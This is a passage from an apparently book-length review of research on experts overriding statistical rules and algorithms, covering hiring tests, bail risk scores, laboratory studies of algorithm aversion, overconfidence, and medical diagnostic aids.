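For a yes-or-no prediction, it is easy to work out what a set of overrides does to accuracy. Let *a* be the rule's accuracy, *d* the share of cases in which the expert overrides it, and *w* the share of those overrides that are right. With only two possible answers, a right override always replaces a wrong answer from the rule, and a wrong override always replaces a right one. The expert therefore gains *dw* and loses *d*(1 − *w*), which gives

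new accuracy = *a* + *d*(2*w* − 1)

Suppose a rule is right 83% of the time, and an expert overrides it in a fifth of cases and is right in 30% of those. The overrides correct the rule's mistake in 6% of all cases and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 14%, so the expert's accuracy is 75%. The table shows the result for other override success rates, with the same rule and number of overrides.

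| Share of overrides that are right | Accuracy after overriding |
|---|---|
| 17% | 70% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 91% |

Overriding a rule improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, however accurate the rule is. An expert who picked cases at random would be right in 17% of them, because that is how often this rule is wrong. The expert who is right 30% of the time is therefore much better than chance at finding the rule's mistakes, but he still lowers accuracy. He may well remember a respectable number of successes. The better the rule, the harder it is to reach one half, because the expert has to find a group of cases in which a generally reliable rule is wrong half the time.

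These figures match the experienced clinicians' drop from 83% to 75%, but so do many others. The rule was wrong in 17% of cases, so the clinicians can't have rightly overridden it in more than 17%. Their accuracy was 8 percentage points below the rule's, so they can't have wrongly overridden it in more than 25%. They could have overridden the rule in as few as 8% of cases, always wrongly, or in as many as 42%, rightly in 17% and wrongly in 25%.

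Measuring whether an expert's overrides are usually right also takes many decisions. If 30% of them are right, it takes about 50 overrides to have a good chance of showing that the expert is right less than half the time. If he overrides the formula in one case out of five, that means about 250 decisions with known outcomes.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If missing an attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to overrule a forecast of "no attack" whenever the override has more than a one in ten chance of being right. But the designer of the rule could also allow for this by having it raise the alarm at a lower probability. An expert who overrules for this reason may accept the rule's estimate of the risk. Studies of real decisions have to separate disagreement about how bad each error is from disagreement about the facts.

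These studies also have missing outcomes, because an override often removes the evidence needed to judge it. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that had started testing applicants for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed. Half left within 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training.

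After a location started using the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer than the researchers would otherwise have expected. This shows that the test helped managers hire better, but not whether the test would have done better still on its own.

To study that, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. A manager makes one each time he hires a yellow applicant while leaving a green one unhired, or a red applicant while leaving a green or yellow one. They divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool to get an exception rate. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. Six greens are left unhired, so hiring the yellow counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, the maximum, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools was 22%.

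Managers who made more exceptions hired worse people, the opposite of what should have happened if they made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked. Among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with jobs that lasted 6 to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the introduction of the test.

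Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but managers passed over some applicants one month and hired them later. Their time in the job can be compared with that of the applicants chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen first, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds chosen first, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is the closest the study comes to scoring individual overrides. It covers only applicants who were still available and whom a manager eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who were never hired.

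The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned him down would appear to have overruled the test. However, the pattern held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. Managers might have accepted less loyal workers to get faster ones, but there was no sign that exceptions raised hourly output among the quarter of employees for whom it was recorded.

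These results justify some suspicion of managers who often overrule the test. They don't show that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful when the job is complex. The recruiters in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

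*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

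Some of these overrides may reflect only a judge's preference for releasing more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% the algorithm rated safest. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did but used a different cutoff would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so any judge who did worse must have ranked them less accurately.

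The comparison requires knowing how the 80% of defendants the algorithm rated safest would have behaved if all had been released, but judges had detained some of them. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone in the low-risk group, and their results come close to showing how the whole group would have behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a straight line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. They repeated this for groups defined by stricter and looser cut-offs.

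An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

The judges' overall record was poor enough that releasing every defendant would have lowered the rate of misconduct per person released. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because more people would have been free.

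Without the random assignment, the researchers would have had to assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The result therefore depends heavily on the straight line. Several judges released everyone in the lowest-risk groups, so the line does not have to extend far beyond the data there. In a more cautious version, which stops the line at the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

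Worse predictions can count as mistakes in the bail study because the law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing is harder to score because judges may weigh other aims. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges in Virginia were lenient with young offenders despite their high risk scores. A judge who thinks that youth makes an offender less blameworthy can accept the score and still pass a short sentence.

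Judges do respond to the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, and suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

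Elections also seem to affect whether judges overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, report that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges' willingness to overrule evidently depended on more than their view of the defendant, and fear of blame is an obvious possible reason.

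### Admissions officers who saw one of two scores

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information. One was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores on a ten-point scale to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

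When the models disagreed, showing the higher score increased the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be random variation. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one point, but even one point would have improved these applicants' chances by roughly a quarter, because the university admitted only about 4% of them. The study shows that the officers did not follow the score mechanically, but the score may still have influenced their decisions.

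The study also can't show whether the officers or the models were right. The university never learns how the applicants it rejects would have done there, and Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only whether the decision changes with the score. The models had learned to predict the admissions office's past decisions, so even a perfectly accurate score would not have identified better students. An officer who ignored the score was therefore not rejecting a method shown to be better, and the result is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

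The officers may have given the score little weight, or given it some weight but treated a difference of a point or two as noise. Treating it as noise would have been reasonable, since the two models' scores for the same applicant typically differed by about that much. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, never as a recommendation.

### Experts whose overrides helped

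About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. This was not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of his cases predicted his results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for statistical noise. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants. Police work was the only background that made a detectable difference, with former officers less likely to be among the better judges. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no detectable difference.

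The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on warnings from the pretrial services officer, such as a threat to a witness. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This evidence is less secure than the main result. To get groups large enough to compare, Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as highly skilled if the estimated probability that he did worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably includes some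 judges who did worse.

The facts that helped the better judges were common. Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a printed report that listed the algorithm's inputs along with other details, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. The designers of a later algorithm could therefore find much of what the better judges knew in that report.

Experts can also notice when the algorithm has gone wrong. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others on a child-welfare hotline, where staff decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score they were shown misstated the risk, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues found that call-screening staff in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the rates at which they investigated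 Black and white children to 9%, compared with 20% under the algorithm alone. This made the rates more equal, but it doesn't establish whether the decisions were also more accurate.

An expert with extra information can average his forecast with the formula's instead of simply accepting or overruling it. Blattberg and Hoch, in a 1990 study of business forecasts that Dawes and colleagues discuss, recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight, because the managers had information that was not in the model. Averaging works for forecasts of quantities, where a manager who is wrong moves the answer only halfway towards his mistake. A judge can average his estimate of a probability with the formula's, but he must still either release or detain the defendant.

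## Laboratory experiments on rejecting algorithmic advice

Records from firms and courts can show that experts overruled a better algorithm, but they seldom show why. In a laboratory, researchers can choose a task with known answers, measure how accurate the algorithm and the participants are, and change one circumstance at a time. But most participants are students or online workers trying to earn a few dollars on a task they have never done before.

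### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" to describe the results of five studies in which they asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In three of the studies, held in a university laboratory, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They read real past applicants' details, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates on a mixture of grades, fellow students' respect and career success. In the other two studies, online workers predicted each American state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, using five facts about the state, including its population rank and number of major airports. In both tasks the model used the same data as the participants.

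Four of the studies first divided participants at random into four groups. One group made practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each, another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and the fourth had no practice. In the remaining study, everyone did both. Practice lasted 15 rounds in the business school task and 10 in the airline task.

Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their pay. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was an earlier participant whose forecasts they had watched. The first study had ten paid forecasts, and participants earned a dollar for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth. The airline task had only one paid forecast, worth a dollar if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank it was off.

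The model was better at both tasks. Its forecasts of the students' success correlated 0.53 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and the participants' average error was 15 to 29% larger. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for the participants, whose errors were nearly twice as large. Betting on the human was therefore a mistake on average in every group, which is a condition for algorithm aversion that many field studies cannot meet. The mistake cost little, though. In the first study, the model would have earned a participant $1.78, and the participant's own forecasts $1.38.

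The largest of the five was an airline study with 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of its data, gives the number who bet on the model in each group. The table combines these numbers with the original paper's confidence ratings, which range from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Forecasts seen in practice | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in self |
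|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Own | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Model's | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Of the participants who had not seen the model's forecasts, 57% bet on the model, compared with 43% of those who had. Whether participants had seen their own forecasts go wrong made no detectable difference. In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of people who had watched the model beat the human, although in the smaller airline study that result could have been due to chance.

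Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study the share was lower, about two-thirds judging by the reported tests. The other third had done at least as well as the model over the 15 forecasts they saw, so it was reasonable for them to choose their own forecasts, although that evidence was misleading. In the largest study, only about one in ten were in this position.

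Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the model make errors cannot be the whole explanation. In the group that skipped the practice, 46% refused to use the model before seeing it do anything.

### Confidence after errors

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people reject algorithms because they lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. A driver will probably shrug off choosing a slow detour, but may stop using a satellite navigation system that chooses the same one. In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it. Seeing the human's forecasts reduced confidence in the human only in the study where the human was a stranger. Even there, confidence in the stranger fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while confidence in the model fell by about 0.4.

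This suggests two kinds of leniency. People forgave themselves almost completely, and they forgave a stranger more readily than they forgave the model. The second kind is closer to what the explanation claims, but the evidence for it comes from a single study of 354 people.

The participants also started with expectations that were far too high. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had seen the relevant forecasts expected about 15 from the model and 8 from themselves. Both expectations were about half as high, so on this measure people marked down the model and themselves in the same proportion. Some of the apparent harshness towards the model may be disappointment after expecting too much.

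Other research supports both accounts. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites earlier findings that people often credit algorithms with near-perfect performance and quickly lose trust in them after an error, however serious it was. Experiments by Dijkstra, described by Logg and colleagues, fit neither account well. People agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a person, and still did after seeing the system make mistakes.

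Loss of confidence does not fully account for the bets either. In the last row of the table, people who had seen both sets of forecasts still had more confidence in the model than in themselves, yet 58% bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People apparently need to be clearly more confident in the model before they will bet on it, and seeing its errors reduces that difference in confidence. Research by Woolley and Risen, cited by Logg and colleagues, may explain why a small difference is not enough. In that research, people followed their intuition even while recognising that another answer was more likely to be correct.

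Beliefs about learning may also matter. Participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out that someone who thinks an algorithm follows fixed rules could take an error as evidence that the rules are bad, while expecting a person to do better next time. People showed little sign of such improvement in these tasks. In the first study, their average error was 26.7 percentiles in practice and 26.6 in the paid round, although the second figure includes some who had not practised.

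Lombrozo also doubted that "aversion" was the right word. A person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without disliking Indian food, and people who trust their own judgment over a model's may believe they are applying a better algorithm, one that uses background knowledge the model lacks. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it does not affect the finding that people chose the worse forecaster, which is all the definition requires.

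### The same advice under two labels

Four years later, Logg and colleagues published what looked like the opposite result. When they compared identical advice under two labels, people moved their answers further towards the advice labelled "algorithm". The advice was always the average of many earlier participants' answers, so both labels were true. The table shows the average weight of advice in the first three experiments.

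| Judgement | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of a song | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also showed the materials of the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them reached through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give advice labelled as human 0.14 more weight than advice labelled as algorithmic, but participants gave it about 0.11 less.

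In a further experiment with the photograph, 52 people could choose their adviser, and 39 of them chose the algorithm over another participant.

However, people can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In another experiment, with 671 people, some participants learned that their advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm using all 314 estimates. Those advised by one person should have moved about halfway towards the advice, but they moved 24% of the way. Those advised by the algorithm should have moved almost the whole way, because their own guess was only one more to add to the 314, but they moved 34% of the way, a larger shortfall than in the other group.

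The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, so someone guessing a stranger's weight with their help faced a different choice from a patient choosing between a doctor and a computer. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and that this preference may outweigh any appreciation of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Önkal and others in which people adjusting forecasts gave more weight to advice from a human than to advice from a statistical method.

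### Oneself as the rival

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how well the algorithm had done, and the groups in Dietvorst's experiments that saw no performance data either favoured the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers nonetheless often cite Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

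The experiments also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. To see how much this mattered, Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task, left out the practice rounds, and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. They chose before making an estimate or seeing any facts about the state, so they could not have been defending an answer they had already reached.

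Both groups had nearly the same confidence in the algorithm, 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale. People rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 and in a fellow participant's at 2.53. The algorithm was therefore less popular in the second group because people trusted themselves more than a fellow participant, not because they had less confidence in the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their studies. More people bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

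Experts can also have more confidence in their own judgement when a task seems easy. In one of the 2015 studies, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The first group was more confident in its own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67) and less likely to choose the model. Both groups had about the same confidence in the model.

Working experts are usually in the situation where people are least likely to choose the algorithm, because the alternative is their own judgement and they will see the algorithm make mistakes if they use it for long. Someone choosing between a subordinate's estimate and a program's is closer to the people who chose the algorithm 88% of the time, at least until the program's errors become known.

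### Objective tasks and uncertain ones

People also seem to trust algorithms more with some tasks than with others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, distinguish objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, from subjective ones, which seem to depend on opinion or intuition. They ran online advertisements for financial and dating advice. For financial advice, 1.6% of viewers clicked when the advertisement offered an algorithm and 1.8% when it offered a human adviser. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5% and 2.1%.

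These clicks show a preference, but nobody had shown that the algorithm gave better dating advice, so the people who avoided it may have been right. A second experiment is more informative because the task stayed the same and only its description varied between the two groups compared. Participants predicted a stock index and could rely on an algorithm. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, so a few sentences about the task changed how much people relied on it. Among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36.

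The distinction does not explain every result. Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm when predicting romantic attraction, a highly subjective task. However, they were making predictions for a fictional stranger, and the alternative was the opinion of 48 other laypeople. The people who clicked on dating advertisements presumably wanted advice for themselves, and the human alternative was an adviser. Either difference could explain the reversal.

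Castelo and colleagues conducted six studies, including two field studies with more than 56,000 participants in total, but all six concerned consumers. For professional decisions, their more useful finding may be that people are less persuaded by evidence that an algorithm performs better when the task is subjective. An officer who thinks of judging an enemy's intentions as a matter of intuition might likewise be less persuaded by a program's record, if it had one.

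Uncertainty has a separate effect. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes experiments he ran with Soaham Bharti. They propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

A person like this can prefer a forecaster who is worse on average. Suppose, for illustration, that displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always 9 units off causes a displeasure of 3. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and 25 units off the other half causes a displeasure of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. The human's average error is 12.5, compared with the model's 9, but this person would still prefer the human because he is sometimes exactly right.

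Dietvorst and Bharti gave people forecasting tasks with different amounts of unavoidable uncertainty. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but it was less likely to make a perfect forecast in the more uncertain tasks, as any forecaster would be. In those tasks, participants were more likely to choose their own predictions over the algorithm's, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

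Preferring a gamble can be reasonable. If a forecast is useful only when it is nearly exact, average error is the wrong measure, and it makes sense to choose whichever forecast is most likely to be nearly perfect. The mistake in these experiments was believing that one's own forecasts were more likely than the algorithm's to be that accurate.

The 2015 studies fit this account poorly. In the largest, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, even in the groups where most people bet on their own forecasts. The hope of a perfect forecast may explain why people reject models in very uncertain tasks, but not why they did so in the airline task, where the model's forecasts were close to the truth.

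### National security professionals

Nearly all of these participants were amateurs. To find out whether experts behave differently, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in national security, mostly U.S. government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 online workers. The professionals were 67 men and 3 women and averaged 46 years old. The online workers were about equally divided between men and women and averaged 39. Both groups rated how often they made forecasts at work on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The professionals averaged 3.73 and the online workers 2.29, so many of the experts did not forecast every day.

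Both groups made four judgements. They guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave the probability of three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American or European Union country, or the Union itself, imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
- the United Kingdom invoking Article 50, which starts the process of leaving the European Union, before July 2017

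The professionals were meant to have an advantage only on the second and third events. Participants answered each question, saw advice, and could then revise their answer. The advice for the three forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament and was labeled either as an algorithm's estimate or as the average estimate of the tournament's forecasters. More accurate answers earned more entries in a raffle, with a prize of an iPad for the professionals and $10 for the online workers.

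The online workers gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled "algorithm", as in the earlier experiments. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.30 typical in research on advice. The two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations in the weight they gave to advice, about twice the overall effect of the label (0.29). People who said they were more familiar with algorithms also gave the advice less weight, whichever label they saw.

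Discounting the advice seems to have made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. When the advice was labeled as coming from a human, the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the online workers used it more and made better forecasts than the professionals.

This part of the result is much weaker than the part about weight, because it depends on how three events turned out. Logg and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores better, on which a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The advice on Tesla was a 20% chance, and it scored 0.08 because Tesla fell 3,770 cars short. The advice on Article 50 was 54%, and it scored 0.42. The advice on cyber sanctions was 12%, and it scored 1.55 because the sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline.

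The advice therefore scored 0.68 on average, worse than answering 50% to every question. Anyone who began above 12% on cyber sanctions and moved towards the advice made their forecast worse. Following the advice would have looked even worse if Tesla had delivered a few thousand more cars. Relying on the pooled forecast of a large tournament is sensible before the outcome is known, so the professionals probably followed a poor strategy, but showing this from results would take far more than three questions.

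### Whether experts discount all advice

Experts may simply discount advice from anybody, which would explain the professionals' behaviour without any distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite a 2011 study by Jacobson and others in which experienced attorneys estimating jury verdicts gave less weight than law students did to a second opinion from another person.

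Only 61 professionals in the experiment completed all four judgements, so about 30 saw each label. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed a preference for either label as large as the one laypeople showed. The results indicate that the professionals had a weaker preference for algorithms than laypeople, or none, but cannot establish that they treated machines and people exactly alike.

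An expert who ignores everyone's advice still shows algorithm aversion when the algorithm is more accurate than he is. But what might change his mind depends on the cause. Presenting the algorithm's estimate as a colleague's would help if he distrusts machines, but not if he overrates himself.

The professionals also discounted the advice without having seen the algorithm make a mistake. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues described cannot explain this, because it occurs only after people see an algorithm make errors. Both effects could influence the same expert, who might give the algorithm too little weight at first and even less after seeing it fail for the first time.

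### Knowledge and overconfidence

In the baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, the people who knew more about the game used a helpful decision rule less and did worse. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) adds that these people, identified by a quiz on the rules of baseball, were also more confident in their performance, which suggests that overconfidence led them to neglect the decision rule.

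Because the researchers did not decide who knew about baseball, the fans may have differed from the others in ways besides knowledge. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) avoids this problem by varying what basketball fans knew about the games they were predicting. Fans who learned the teams' names became more confident and less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics. They tended to back familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

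The team names did contain information, because a fan knows things about a famous team that a table of statistics leaves out. The fans' mistake was to give this knowledge more weight than it deserved. An expert might make the same mistake by overruling a forecast about a person because that person looks tired.

Sieck and Arkes review experiments on financial judgement in which professionals behaved similarly. When Ashton gave 91 auditors a simple equation for rating bonds, only 2 used it consistently. Whitecotton asked financial analysts how confident they were in their ability to forecast earnings, and the more confident ones later relied less on a decision aid. These studies show that confidence and neglect of decision aids go together, but something else might cause both, such as a belief that rating bonds is an auditor's professional duty.

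Sieck and Arkes tried to change people's confidence to see whether this changed how much they used an equation. Participants read five facts about a prospective juror and judged whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could look at an equation's answers, which were right 77% of the time. In three experiments, participants rarely looked, did worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

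In the first two experiments, feedback did not reduce this overconfidence, even when participants learned the right answers. In the third, stronger feedback showed participants how their stated confidence compared with their actual success. Their overconfidence fell, they relied more on the equation, and their judgements improved. This is the best evidence in this group of studies that overconfidence causes people to neglect an algorithm. However, the participants in the first experiment were 114 psychology students, and an expert with 20 years of practice may be harder to persuade that he is overconfident.

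The failure of ordinary feedback matters because many experts receive nothing more. A forecaster who learns only whether each prediction was right can always explain away the wrong ones. To show him that he is right 60% of the time when he claims to be 85% sure, somebody must record his confidence over many cases, which is close to the scorekeeping that Meehl wanted.

### Replications and later findings

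The finding that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err has held up in at least one independent test. *Replication report resources* describes a 2021 replication by Jung and Seiter of the largest airline study. They found an effect close to the original, a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share of participants who used the model. This is the only published replication of that study, according to the same source, which is surprisingly little checking for such a widely cited result.

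There is less support for a general preference for humans over algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary results from a range of settings in which people chose between a human and an algorithm, and they were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. An even split can hide strong preferences in both directions, so it does not show that most people are indifferent.

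The algorithms in the main experiments produced a single number, and participants in the 2015 studies thought them poor at learning from mistakes. Dietvorst suggests in the Chicago Booth article that people may think a machine-learning system more capable of near-perfect forecasts because it can improve, even if its past record is no better. People might be even more forgiving of a language model that revises its answer when they point out an error, or less forgiving if the revised answer is also wrong. The airline experiment did not test this, because participants could only watch the model and then accept or reject it. Logg and colleagues note that later work by Dietvorst's team found people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they can adjust its output.

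The common claim that experts reject algorithms more than laypeople do has less support than it appears to. Protte and Mir Djawadi write that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field, and cite two sources. One is Logg's experiment with the security professionals, in which experts resisted advice whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, write more cautiously that managers and other professionals in some cases rely less on an algorithm than on a human adviser, depending heavily on the context.

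Experts may therefore reject an algorithm's advice without objecting to machines in particular. Of these groups, the security professionals most resemble military commanders, but they were forecasting car sales and sanctions for a chance to win an iPad, with no superior to answer to and no lives at risk. Researchers have since tested future officers directly. For example, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied cadets at the United States Military Academy.

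## Physicians and decision aids in hospitals and trials

Physicians have had diagnostic programs to consult since the early 1970s. Unlike most people in the laboratory experiments, they are trained for the task, treat real patients and may work with the same software for months. Some later trials scored the program alone, the physicians alone and the two together, which gives an idea of how much good advice the physicians did not use.

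### A program for abdominal pain

Sudden abdominal pain can mean appendicitis, which may need an operation, or something that will pass by itself. In Leeds, F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built a program to tell the causes apart. According to *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a later commentary on their work, the program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of seven common diagnoses, including pain with no specific disease behind it.

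This is the same calculation that shifted the odds on Professor Glotz's Friday outing, with symptoms in place of his tiredness. The Leeds team used data from real patients to work out how often each symptom occurred in each disease. Several researchers at the time wanted to use doctors' estimates instead, which would have made large surveys unnecessary.

In a trial with 552 patients, the program diagnosed 91.5% correctly, compared with 81.2% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The clinicians also improved during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons opened far fewer abdomens that turned out to need no surgery. After the trial ended in August 1972, both figures rose back towards their old levels. The improvement may have come from the program's answers, or from collecting the same facts about every patient, which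 the program required.

A later British trial of the program had similar results. The accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, the rate of burst appendices fell by about half, and deaths fell by 22%. The doctors mostly liked the program. The trial compared these results with the period before the program arrived, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed.

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported the opposite from three Scottish hospitals. Across 6,962 cases, clinicians were right 65% of the time, compared with 48 to 59% for one program of this type and 56 to 62% for an amended version. Grove and Meehl had argued that a formula would rarely lose all its advantage over clinicians when used in a new clinic. In Scotland it apparently did, so surgeons there who ignored the computer were using the more accurate method.

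### A cardiac rule that physicians left in its dispenser

Emergency physicians often admit patients with chest pain to a coronary care unit and then find that their hearts are healthy. In the early 1980s, researchers developed a formula that used four facts from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of acute ischemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle. They tested it on 2,320 patients at six New England hospitals, and it reduced coronary care admissions of patients without ischemia by 30%.

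Corey and Merenstein tested the formula at a community hospital in Pittsburgh (*Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, 1987). During a randomised phase, with researchers present and consent forms to complete, staff enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients. The researchers then dropped the paperwork, put the worksheets in a dispenser and visited once a week. Working out a patient's risk took 30 to 60 seconds. In this second phase, physicians used the formula for 2 of 71 eligible patients.

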